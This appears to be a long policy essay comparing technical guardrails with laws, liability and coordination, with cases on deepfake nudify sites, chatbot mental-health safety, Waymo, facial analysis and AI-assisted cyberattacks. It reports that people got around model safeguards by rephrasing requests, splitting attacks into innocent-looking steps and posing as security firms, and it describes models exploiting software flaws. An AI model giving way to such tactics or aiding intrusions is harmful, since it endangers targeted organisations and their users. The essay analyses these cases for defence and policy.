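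Group chats and reviews of one another's code did not reliably help, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Having the manager name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually did help. Averaged over the five models, a lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent over an ordinary team. Results varied by model, and the most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification, which together added about 32 points.

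A safety lead of this kind is a few sentences in a prompt, so adding one means changing software, as with any technical measure. But it works by settling who is responsible for what, as a building firm does when it appoints a safety officer. Both definitions fit, and choosing between them would not help anyone decide how to run the team.

The finding may not apply to every team. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the narrowest gap, 3 points, after having the widest in the first task. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gaps less well. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy.

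### Good guardrails with partial coverage

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed evidence up to December 2025 with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Developers could not fully prevent their systems from helping with even obviously harmful requests, such as instructions for committing a crime. Users sometimes got round refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, and one project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Later in 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* reported that some defences had become hard to break while others failed quickly and cheaply, depending on the company and the type of danger.

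Developers can compensate for weak safeguards by layering them. If a model's safety training stops 70% of harmful attempts and a separate filter stops 70% of the rest, together they stop 91%. But if every attempt that gets past the training also gets past the filter, the filter adds nothing and the total stays at 70%. Real combinations presumably fall somewhere between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, concluded that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can give much stronger protection.

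Layered safeguards protect people only where someone puts them in place. Bengio and colleagues write that effective technical safeguards don't ensure safety on their own, because adoption varies between developers and between uses. The clearest gap is in open-weight models, whose users can remove the guardrails. At the time of the review, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models.

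A simple formula combines these considerations. Let *e* be the effectiveness of a guardrail, meaning the share of harmful attempts that it stops where it applies. Let *c* be its coverage, the share of all harmful attempts that take place on systems with the guardrail. And let *s*, for substitution, be the share of stopped attempts that then succeed with an unguarded model. Compared with having no guardrail at all, harm falls by

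*e* × *c* × (1 − *s*)

As an invented example, suppose 300 of 1,000 harmful attempts take place on systems with the guardrail (*c* = 0.3), which stops 270 of them (*e* = 0.9). If none of those 270 succeeds elsewhere (*s* = 0), harm falls by 27%. If half succeed elsewhere (*s* = 0.5), harm falls by only 13.5%. In both cases, the developer can truthfully report that the guardrail stops 90% of attempts on the systems that have it.

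Engineering mostly determines *e*, while rules and markets mostly determine *c*, because coverage depends on whether laws or app stores require the guardrail and on which company's model people choose. Substitution depends on how capable the unguarded models are and how easy they are to find.

Starting from the 13.5% case, a perfect guardrail would increase the reduction in harm only to 15%. Doubling the coverage would increase it to 27%, and probably further, since people would have fewer unguarded models to turn to. With different starting values, improving the guardrail could help more than extending its coverage. Suppose a guardrail already covers 95% of attempts and stops half of those, and only 5% of the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere. Improving *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 would then increase the reduction from 45% to 81%. Neither calculation depends on whether the harm is happening today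 or might be catastrophic.

The division of labour between engineers and rule-makers is also only approximate. On child safety and sexual images made without consent, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science as comparatively mature and identifies the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and "safeguards that cannot be easily stripped out". Standards and adoption widen coverage, but engineers would also widen it by building guardrails that survive modification, because these would keep working in open-weight models. Conversely, a law that requires developers to test their guardrails can make the guardrails more effective.

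Because the terms multiply, nobody can divide the credit neatly between engineering and rules. Suppose a guardrail with an effectiveness of 0.9 covers 30% of attempts until a law raises that to 60%, and nobody switches models. Harm then falls by 54%. Without the law it would fall by only 27%, so 27 points of the reduction depend on the law. Without the guardrail it would not fall at all, so all 54 points depend on the guardrail. One can still ask how much danger would return without each safeguard, but the two answers can add up to more than the total reduction, as they do here.

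### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally harmful. If the most skilled attackers are also the most likely to run their own unguarded models, harm will fall by a smaller percentage than the number of successful attempts. For the same reason, estimating *c* from ordinary use would be a mistake, because a guardrail might cover 95% of all chatbot conversations but only a third of the malicious ones.

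"Attempt" must also refer to a person's whole effort rather than a single prompt. If a filter stops 90% of prompts and each try is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Developers can reduce that chance by banning people who keep trying, which requires monitoring as well as a filter.

A single number oversimplifies substitution. Some people whom a chatbot refuses will find what they need in a library, and the formula leaves them out unless *s* includes every other route to the same harm. Others will turn to an unguarded model and fail because it is less capable. Accidents may involve hardly any substitution, since a patient whose chatbot declines to guess at a dose doesn't usually look for one that will. The formula also omits the downside of refusing legitimate requests, such as those from a doctor who needs the same information.

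The most serious problem concerns catastrophes, which a single successful attack may be enough to cause. Suppose 20 groups independently attempt an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If safeguards reduce each group's chance by 27%, the chance of at least one success falls only to 78%. To lower it to 10%, safeguards would have to reduce each group's chance by about 95%.

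This supports part of the argument for international agreements, because gaps in coverage matter more when a single successful attempt is a disaster. But a high value for one term in the formula cannot make up for a low value for another. A 95% reduction requires effectiveness and coverage of at least 95% each, and substitution of no more than 5%. Even a treaty that every country obeyed would not achieve that if the guardrails stopped only half of all attempts. Preventing this kind of catastrophe would therefore require better engineering as well as wider rules, unless states banned the dangerous models.

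### Four questions to ask of a measure

A label such as "technical" says something about how a measure works but little about why anyone would use it. Four questions give a fuller description:

- *Where in the chain of harm does it act?* The chain runs from training a model, through its release and use, to the damage itself.
- *What does it change?* It might change a model, a device, what somebody knows, or who has permission to do something.
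- *Who must act?* This includes everyone whose cooperation the measure needs, not only the person who designs it.
- *What makes them act?* Possible reasons include profit, reputation, professional habit, a contract and the threat of a fine.

Knowing where a measure acts and what it changes helps to estimate its effectiveness, while knowing who acts and why helps to estimate its coverage. Several of the groupings Saeri and colleagues tried correspond to one of these questions. For instance, sorting by stage roughly groups measures by where they act, and sorting by actor groups them by who takes the action. A catalogue has to favour some questions because it needs one main heading for each measure, but somebody deciding what to do about a particular risk can ask all four.

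| Measure | Where it acts | What it changes | Who must act | What might make them act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | During a crash | The car | Carmaker and passenger | Vehicle standards, habit, fines |
| Output filter | When a model answers | Software | Developer or app maker | Reputation, customers, law |
| Testing before release | Before the public can use a model | What the developer knows | Testers, then whoever approves the release | Company policy, law |
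| Safety lead in a team of AI agents | While the agents work | Who is responsible | Whoever sets up the team | Wanting a program that works, a client's contract |
| Check on a chip's location | Before or during training | What inspectors know | Chipmakers and chip owners | Export rules, a treaty |

Answering the questions takes longer than applying a label, and it doesn't show which measure is best. People will also disagree about some of the answers, especially about motives, but these disagreements are about facts that someone could investigate, such as whether a company would keep a filter that drove customers away. The last column can also change while the rest of a row stays the same. For example, a well-known company may install an output filter to protect its reputation, while an anonymous app maker may install the same filter only when an app store or a court forces it to.

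## Present-day harms: guardrails, laws and lawsuits

Well-known companies already use several guardrails to stop users from making sexual deepfakes. A developer can remove sexual pictures from its training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E 3, and can train the model to refuse certain requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* also describes filters on the model's inputs and outputs. These are often classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell harmful material from harmless. One classifier checks the request and blocks it if, say, the user asks to remove the clothes from a classmate's photo. Another checks the finished picture before the user sees it, which can catch harmful results from requests that sounded innocent.

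People sometimes get round these filters. A bigger problem is that many tools for making sexual deepfakes have no such filters, because they are built to make these images. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, describes a test of ten "nudify" websites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. The ten most popular sites attracted more than 38 million visits in October 2026. A better classifier would not help on such sites, because the owners have no reason to install it.

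Open-weight models make such sites easier to build. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can often switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code. Clifford cites researchers who undid the safety training of several early Llama models for under $200. Hugging Face, a website where people share models and run small apps called Spaces, forbids sexual images made without consent. But only 3% of the Spaces audited by the research group AI Forensics moderated their own output, The Next Web reports.

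Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was a different kind of failure because one company controlled both the model and the platform. In late December 2025 Grok became able to edit pictures, and users then made and shared an "avalanche" of sexualized deepfakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). X could have blocked such edits before the launch. In mid-January it announced restrictions on undressing real people, after Britain's regulator had opened an investigation and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. The case is strong evidence against the claim that guardrails are enough.

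### The European Union's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly makes the EU's AI Act easier to comply with. It postpones the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But from 2 December 2026 it also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

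The bans bind providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without much technical work. Two companies could therefore offer the same image model, one legally with good filters and the other illegally without them.

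The Omnibus requires guardrails to match the state of the art and demonstrably work. It gives examples, including refusal training, output filters and systems for detecting abuse, but does not specify which ones a company must build, so engineers still choose the design. The required standard should rise as their techniques improve.

A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the banned material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo at home falls under criminal law instead. The rules make some allowance for open-weight models, since a developer's response to reported misuse has to be reasonable given how it released the model. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), anyone who removes the guardrails from an open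 model becomes liable for the result. That seems a fair way to divide responsibility, but a regulator still has to find the person who removed the guardrails.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can demand access to a system and inspect a company's premises. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can submit complaints. The Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law, to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading.

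Nine of the ten most popular sites were still online on the ban's first day, and only one, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Germany had given its enforcement agency more than 40 new posts, but Austria had not yet named an authority, as its Green party, Die Grünen, complained in *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, particularly when the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 2027, but the first day does show that a ban doesn't take a website down by itself.

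Enforcement also needs engineering. The person in Mantzarlis's test picture did not exist, so the test could not prove that any site had broken a law protecting identifiable people. Testing with an unsuspecting person's photo would have meant committing the abuse. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process uploaded photos or to have a legal way to test the sites with real photos that people donate. Either would be technical AI governance applied to a present-day harm.

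### Other places to interrupt the harm

A filter acts before anyone has made an image, but other measures can act later. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages: someone gains the ability to do harm, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences while the victim seeks a remedy. The four questions apply to measures at each stage.

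| Where it acts | Measure | What it changes | Who must act | What might make them act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining the ability | Filter in an image generator | Software | Developer | Reputation, the EU ban |
| Gaining the ability | Removing nudify apps from app stores | Access to the tool | Apple and Google | Store policy, regulators |
| Causing the harm | Taking down images within 48 hours | Who can see them | Online platforms | American and British law |
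| Facing the consequences | Prosecution or compensation | The cost of abusing someone | Police, courts, victims | Criminal and civil law |

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at later stages when that works, because early measures tend to block legitimate uses too. For example, a language model that refuses to write anything about violence can't help a crime novelist with a murder scene. That objection is weak against a ban on nudify apps, which have few legitimate uses.

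Acting late is also a serious problem for the victim, because other people may already have seen or copied the image. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, roughly one in six of the Parliament's female members, and four men depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while others had their pictures placed next to links to nudify tools. Shultz and colleagues criticize the EU's earlier rules for acting only after the harm and relying on victims to report it. They want to give duties to search engines, payment firms and web hosts, which could carry them out without altering an AI model.

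Pressure on one intermediary or in one country can leave other routes open. In November 2025, the Dutch online safety centre Offlimits (2025) found no apps specifically for making nudes in the Apple and Google stores, but could easily find nudify websites through Google. The Commission nevertheless says app stores are often the main way to reach nudification apps, perhaps because general photo apps can make nudes without advertising it. Australia's online safety regulator got a UK-based provider to withdraw three popular nudify services from Australia (Biometric Update, *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*), but people elsewhere could still use them.

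### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Chatbots that mishandle a user's distress fit the guardrail argument better, because their developers can change them and have reasons to. Since September 2025, for example, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company has also built software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. Linked accounts help only if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees. Age estimation can protect teenagers whose parents do nothing, though it will sometimes be wrong.

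The best measurements are of the chatbot's answers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to OpenAI's model GPT-5 that the company worked on with more than 170 mental health clinicians and that no law had specified. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of answers that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91%, so the share that fell short dropped by about 60%, from 23% to 9%.

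That is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the standard and ran the test, and better answers are only indirect evidence of less harm. Many people are also at risk. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its then 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for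 the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

#### How a lawsuit can change a design

Liability makes harm expensive for a company and leaves the company to work out how to reduce it, so a judge doesn't need to know how to retrain a language model. For example, if a chatbot contributes to 20 serious injuries a year and the company expects to pay $5 million in half of those cases, its expected bill is $50 million a year. If better crisis responses would prevent 80% of the injuries at a cost of $30 million a year, the company would save $40 million in expected payments and come out $10 million ahead. Tokson and colleagues argue more generally that liability can encourage careful testing.

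Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, may be an example. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and in May 2025 a federal judge let her product-liability claims go ahead. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though no court had ordered it to. Federal regulators were also asking questions by then, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

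Liability is a limited way to get guardrails built. It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, and a company that expects to win in court will spend less on prevention. The anonymous operator of a nudify site can ignore a judgment. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of overstating its product's safety, and the company could respond by improving the product or by no longer calling it safe. A company that is liable for harmful answers but not for unhelpful ones may make its chatbot refuse too often, including when a distressed person needs to talk.

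A direct rule is easier to enforce when the required behaviour is simple. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. An official can check that quickly. A rule for what a chatbot should tell a frightened sixteen-year-old would be much harder to write, so there is a good case for leaving that to clinicians and engineers, with liability giving their employers a reason to listen to them.

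### Driverless cars

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

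The restriction and a software repair address different parts of the problem. By keeping the cars off freeways, California could reduce the danger at once without knowing what was wrong with the code. Engineers still have to fix the software so that the cars recognize closures, and the prospect of returning to freeways gives Waymo a commercial reason to hurry. Because the state controls where the cars may drive and the company controls how they drive, it makes little sense to ask which measure is the "real" remedy.

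Recalls also combine the two. US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect and fix it free of charge, and for a driverless car the fix is often a software update sent over the air. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they might drive past stopped school buses. It had updated the software the month before, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after Waymo said it had made changes. The law could make the company attempt a repair but couldn't guarantee that the repair would work. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports two further recalls, one of which has no fix yet. Until there is a fix, the only way to avoid the danger is to limit where or how the cars drive.

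Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in that result, which depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable. But since 2021 federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so outsiders can check some of the numbers. The rule makes the safety claim easier to believe, even though it doesn't make the cars safer.

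Even an accurate average can leave out a particular danger. No one was injured at the freeway closure, so a count of injury crashes would not include the incident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and organisations, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Part of the fix at a freeway closure might be for the highway patrol to send Waymo the location before the cars arrive, which would require both an agreement and software.

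### When engineering was nearly enough

Facial analysis software may be the best example of the claim. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The programs were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% with Microsoft's program, 34.5% with one from the Chinese company Megvii and 34.7% with IBM's.

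Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' programs again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In about a year, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17.0% for IBM, a reduction of more than 85% for the first two. No law required these improvements. Engineers had the means to make them, and bad publicity seems to have given their employers a reason to.

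The publicity mattered, though. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates that were still 31.4% and 22.5%. People also have to decide how to use the software, even when it becomes more accurate. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Identifying a suspect is a different task from guessing gender, but more accurate software would still make some mistakes at both, and a police department has to decide whether a match is enough to arrest someone.

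Guardrails and better engineering can therefore solve most of the problem when an identifiable company controls the system, outsiders can measure the harm, and the fix costs the company little. Facial analysis met all three conditions. ChatGPT meets the first, but outsiders can rarely see what happens in private conversations, and stricter protections may drive some users away. Waymo's cars are easy to observe and belong to one company, but it took a state order to keep them off California's freeways. Nudify sites are fairly easy to test but often fail the other two conditions.

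If the EU repealed its ban tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would probably keep their filters against sexual deepfakes, and the nudify sites would carry on as before. The ban matters most for those sites and for companies like X that had the means to act but waited. Both need an authority with the power to make them install a guardrail or shut down, and so far the authorities have barely begun to use that power.

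## AI help with cyberattacks

People already use AI to break into computers, so cyberattacks are among present-day harms, but a large enough attack could also be a catastrophe. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported stealing turned out to be useless.

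Attackers could do serious damage before they had AI. In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that spreads by itself, reached about 150 countries within days and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI could cause such large-scale harm without matching people at most tasks, because skill in one dangerous field is enough.

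Developers can't simply remove a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, because defenders need it too. Somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and busy programmers may not treat it as urgent until somebody shows how an attacker could use it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all the relevant knowledge from a model's training data would make the model much less useful for legitimate security work.

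### How much AI helps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from a first look around to complete control. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

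Anthropic tested a narrower skill, turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's protections. Developers have released more capable models since then, so both sets of results probably understate what the best AI can do now.

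Neither test measures uplift, because neither compares people with AI to people without it. A model that finishes an attack alone could give a novice a new ability, but might only save an expert time. Anthropic also reported that employees with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. That suggests a lot of uplift for novices, but it is an anecdote from the company that made the model.

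PHP, an open-source programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, offers a rough comparison of what experts found before and after using AI. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of a memory flaw in 2024, but nobody found a concrete way to exploit it. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. By 11 August, Calif had reported a way for an outsider to run code on a server without logging in.

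AI probably doesn't fully explain those twelve days. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Calif's researcher, Ryan Austin, thinks his knowledge of PHP's earlier bugs mattered and warns that generic prompts won't uncover every flaw. The developers in 2024 also had other bugs to fix that looked more urgent. Still, a model that helps an expert this much would presumably help an expert attacker too.

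### Controlling who gets the help

Of six measures against AI-assisted attacks, the first four control access to help from AI. The other two, patching and coordinated disclosure, make that help less useful to an attacker.

| Measure | Where it acts | What it changes | Who must act | What might make them act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | When someone asks for help | The model's answers | Developer | Reputation, company policy, law |
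| Account monitoring | While someone uses the model | Who keeps access | Developer's investigators | Reputation, company policy |
| Identity-checked access | Before sensitive use | Who can use the full skill | Developer and security professionals | Demand from defenders, fear of misuse |
| Restricted release | Before the public can use a model | Who has the model at all | Company leaders and chosen partners | Company policy, government pressure |
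| Patching | Before an attack reaches the flaw | The vulnerable software | Programmers, then everyone who runs the software | Professional duty, customers, official deadlines |
| Coordinated disclosure | Between discovery and patch | Who knows about the flaw, and when | Finders, programmers, suppliers, governments | Professional norms, wanting early warning next time |

Refusals and classifiers are hard to apply here because a defender and an attacker can type the same request. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude they worked for a security company and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. In April 2026, testers from the UK institute needed about six hours to find a method that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request in a set OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute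 from checking whether the final version worked. Needing six hours of expert work might deter a casual criminal, at least until somebody shares the method, but a government could easily do that much work.

A stricter filter would also block more defenders. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests to find flaws in software, 100 of them from attackers, and a filter that sees only the text blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 90% of legitimate ones. It stops 90 attackers' requests and 8,910 legitimate ones. Now suppose the developer verifies identities, and verified defenders make 80% of the legitimate requests. If the filter applies only to everyone else, it still stops 90 attackers' requests but only 1,782 legitimate ones. The filter is no more accurate, so the improvement comes from knowing who is asking, and it disappears if attackers can steal or fake a verified identity.

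OpenAI introduced a scheme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Software can compare a face with a passport, but people have to decide who counts as a defender. A security company with a contract is an easy case, but a volunteer who maintains important free software may have no employer to vouch for them and may need the help more. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme partly addresses this by giving open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that most people can't use, according to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026).

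Account monitoring can catch people who get past the other checks, because a series of requests that each look harmless may look suspicious together. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign this way. It investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them, and warned the victims. But by then the hackers had broken into some organisations. The warnings were also useful only if the victims acted on them, which no AI company can ensure.

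Restricted release goes furthest. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. No law required this restriction, and it depended on everyone with access keeping the model secure. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a few people had gained unauthorised access through a contractor.

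Even if nobody leaks a model, restricting it only helps for the months that open-weight models need to catch up. How much it helps depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

### Fixing the software

A patch that properly closes a flaw works whichever AI model the attacker uses. An attacker whom ChatGPT refuses to help can switch to an open-weight model, but they still have to find a different flaw or a computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

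Many computers usually remain unpatched after a fix is released. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry used about two months before the attack, so the engineering for supported versions of Windows was finished. But many computers still didn't have the patch. Hospitals had old machines, small budgets and equipment that they couldn't easily switch off for an update.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to give defenders a head start. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and everyone who knows about it keeps quiet until a patch is ready. Secrecy matters even in the last few hours, because an attacker can compare the patched code with the old code to find the flaw.

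OpenAI has proposed a five-stage version for flaws that affect many products, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get an early warning.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plan is settled, maintainers tell more suppliers and operators.
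5. After the patch is out, everyone helps the people who run the software to install it.

Access to early information would depend on an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers would have the final say. Telling more organisations would let more of them prepare before the information becomes public, but would also increase the risk of a leak. OpenAI is asking for advice on how to balance the two.

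Security researchers coordinated disclosure long before they had AI. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the PHP case to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system. Rival companies secretly worked together to fix that flaw in 2008. Moussouris expects many more such efforts now that AI helps so many people examine the same basic software.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

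PHP's developers noticed the memory problem in 2024 and came up with several possible repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since started to allow majority decisions, a change that might have protected more websites in 2024 than a better programmer would have.

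The team is also small. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a mix of volunteers and funded developers, one of whom has to read each report before the team decides on it. AI has given them more to read. Between July and the October release, they published 15 confirmed flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

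Calif's report in August made the repair urgent. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz sent its own findings on 24 August. The maintainers worked for two months on patches for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes companies such as Cloudflare preparing protections in advance. The participants planned to publish everything on 22 October.

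On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. PHP's maintainers still brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it took the video down. On the morning of 21 October a software supplier, Chainguard, released patched versions more than six hours too early, according to Popular AI. The patches for everyone else came out later that day. The maintainers also prepared basic repairs for three older versions that no longer receive regular updates, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

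Engineers found the flaws, wrote the patches and built the temporary protections. Keeping the flaws secret depended on an agreement among companies that often compete, and at least two of the leaks came from companies that already had the information. The most likely penalty is that maintainers will trust those companies less next time. That resembles the small penalties in Ostrom's fishing communities and may well be enough to deter firms that depend on early warnings.

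Some operators shut down or restricted their services instead of waiting for the patches. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that the British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution. Japanese banks also went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Like California's order keeping Waymo off its freeways, these measures reduced the danger at once without repairing any code. They also cut people off from services they needed, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

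#### What attackers achieved

Amazon's decoy servers recorded what looked like an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the first public leak. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*).

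The patches can't explain that early lack of success. Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that on 22 October, only about 1 million of the PHP services visible online to the monitoring company Censys ran a fixed version, while over 41 million still ran an affected one. One day after release, the patches therefore covered about 2% of these services, although some of the 41 million probably had other protection. Experts told Greig that most of the attack code in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions, partly because modern computers have a general defence against attacks on memory. Engineers had built that defence years earlier, without knowing about these flaws.

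Some attacks did eventually succeed. By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six, and another firm, Dream, described a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. The US government had given its civilian agencies until 29 October to install the patches, but most website owners have no such deadline to make them patch.

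Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much the two months of secrecy helped, since the attacks were also difficult to carry out. Repairs were still under way on 19 November, when the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

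### The dispute over cryptography research

A weakness in encryption could be much harder to repair than a flaw in PHP. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates, and replacing an encryption method means changing it in billions of devices. In 2016, the American standards agency began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It published the first finished standards in 2024, and the US government hopes to complete its own switch by 2035. A patch also can't protect messages that a spy has already copied and can decrypt later.

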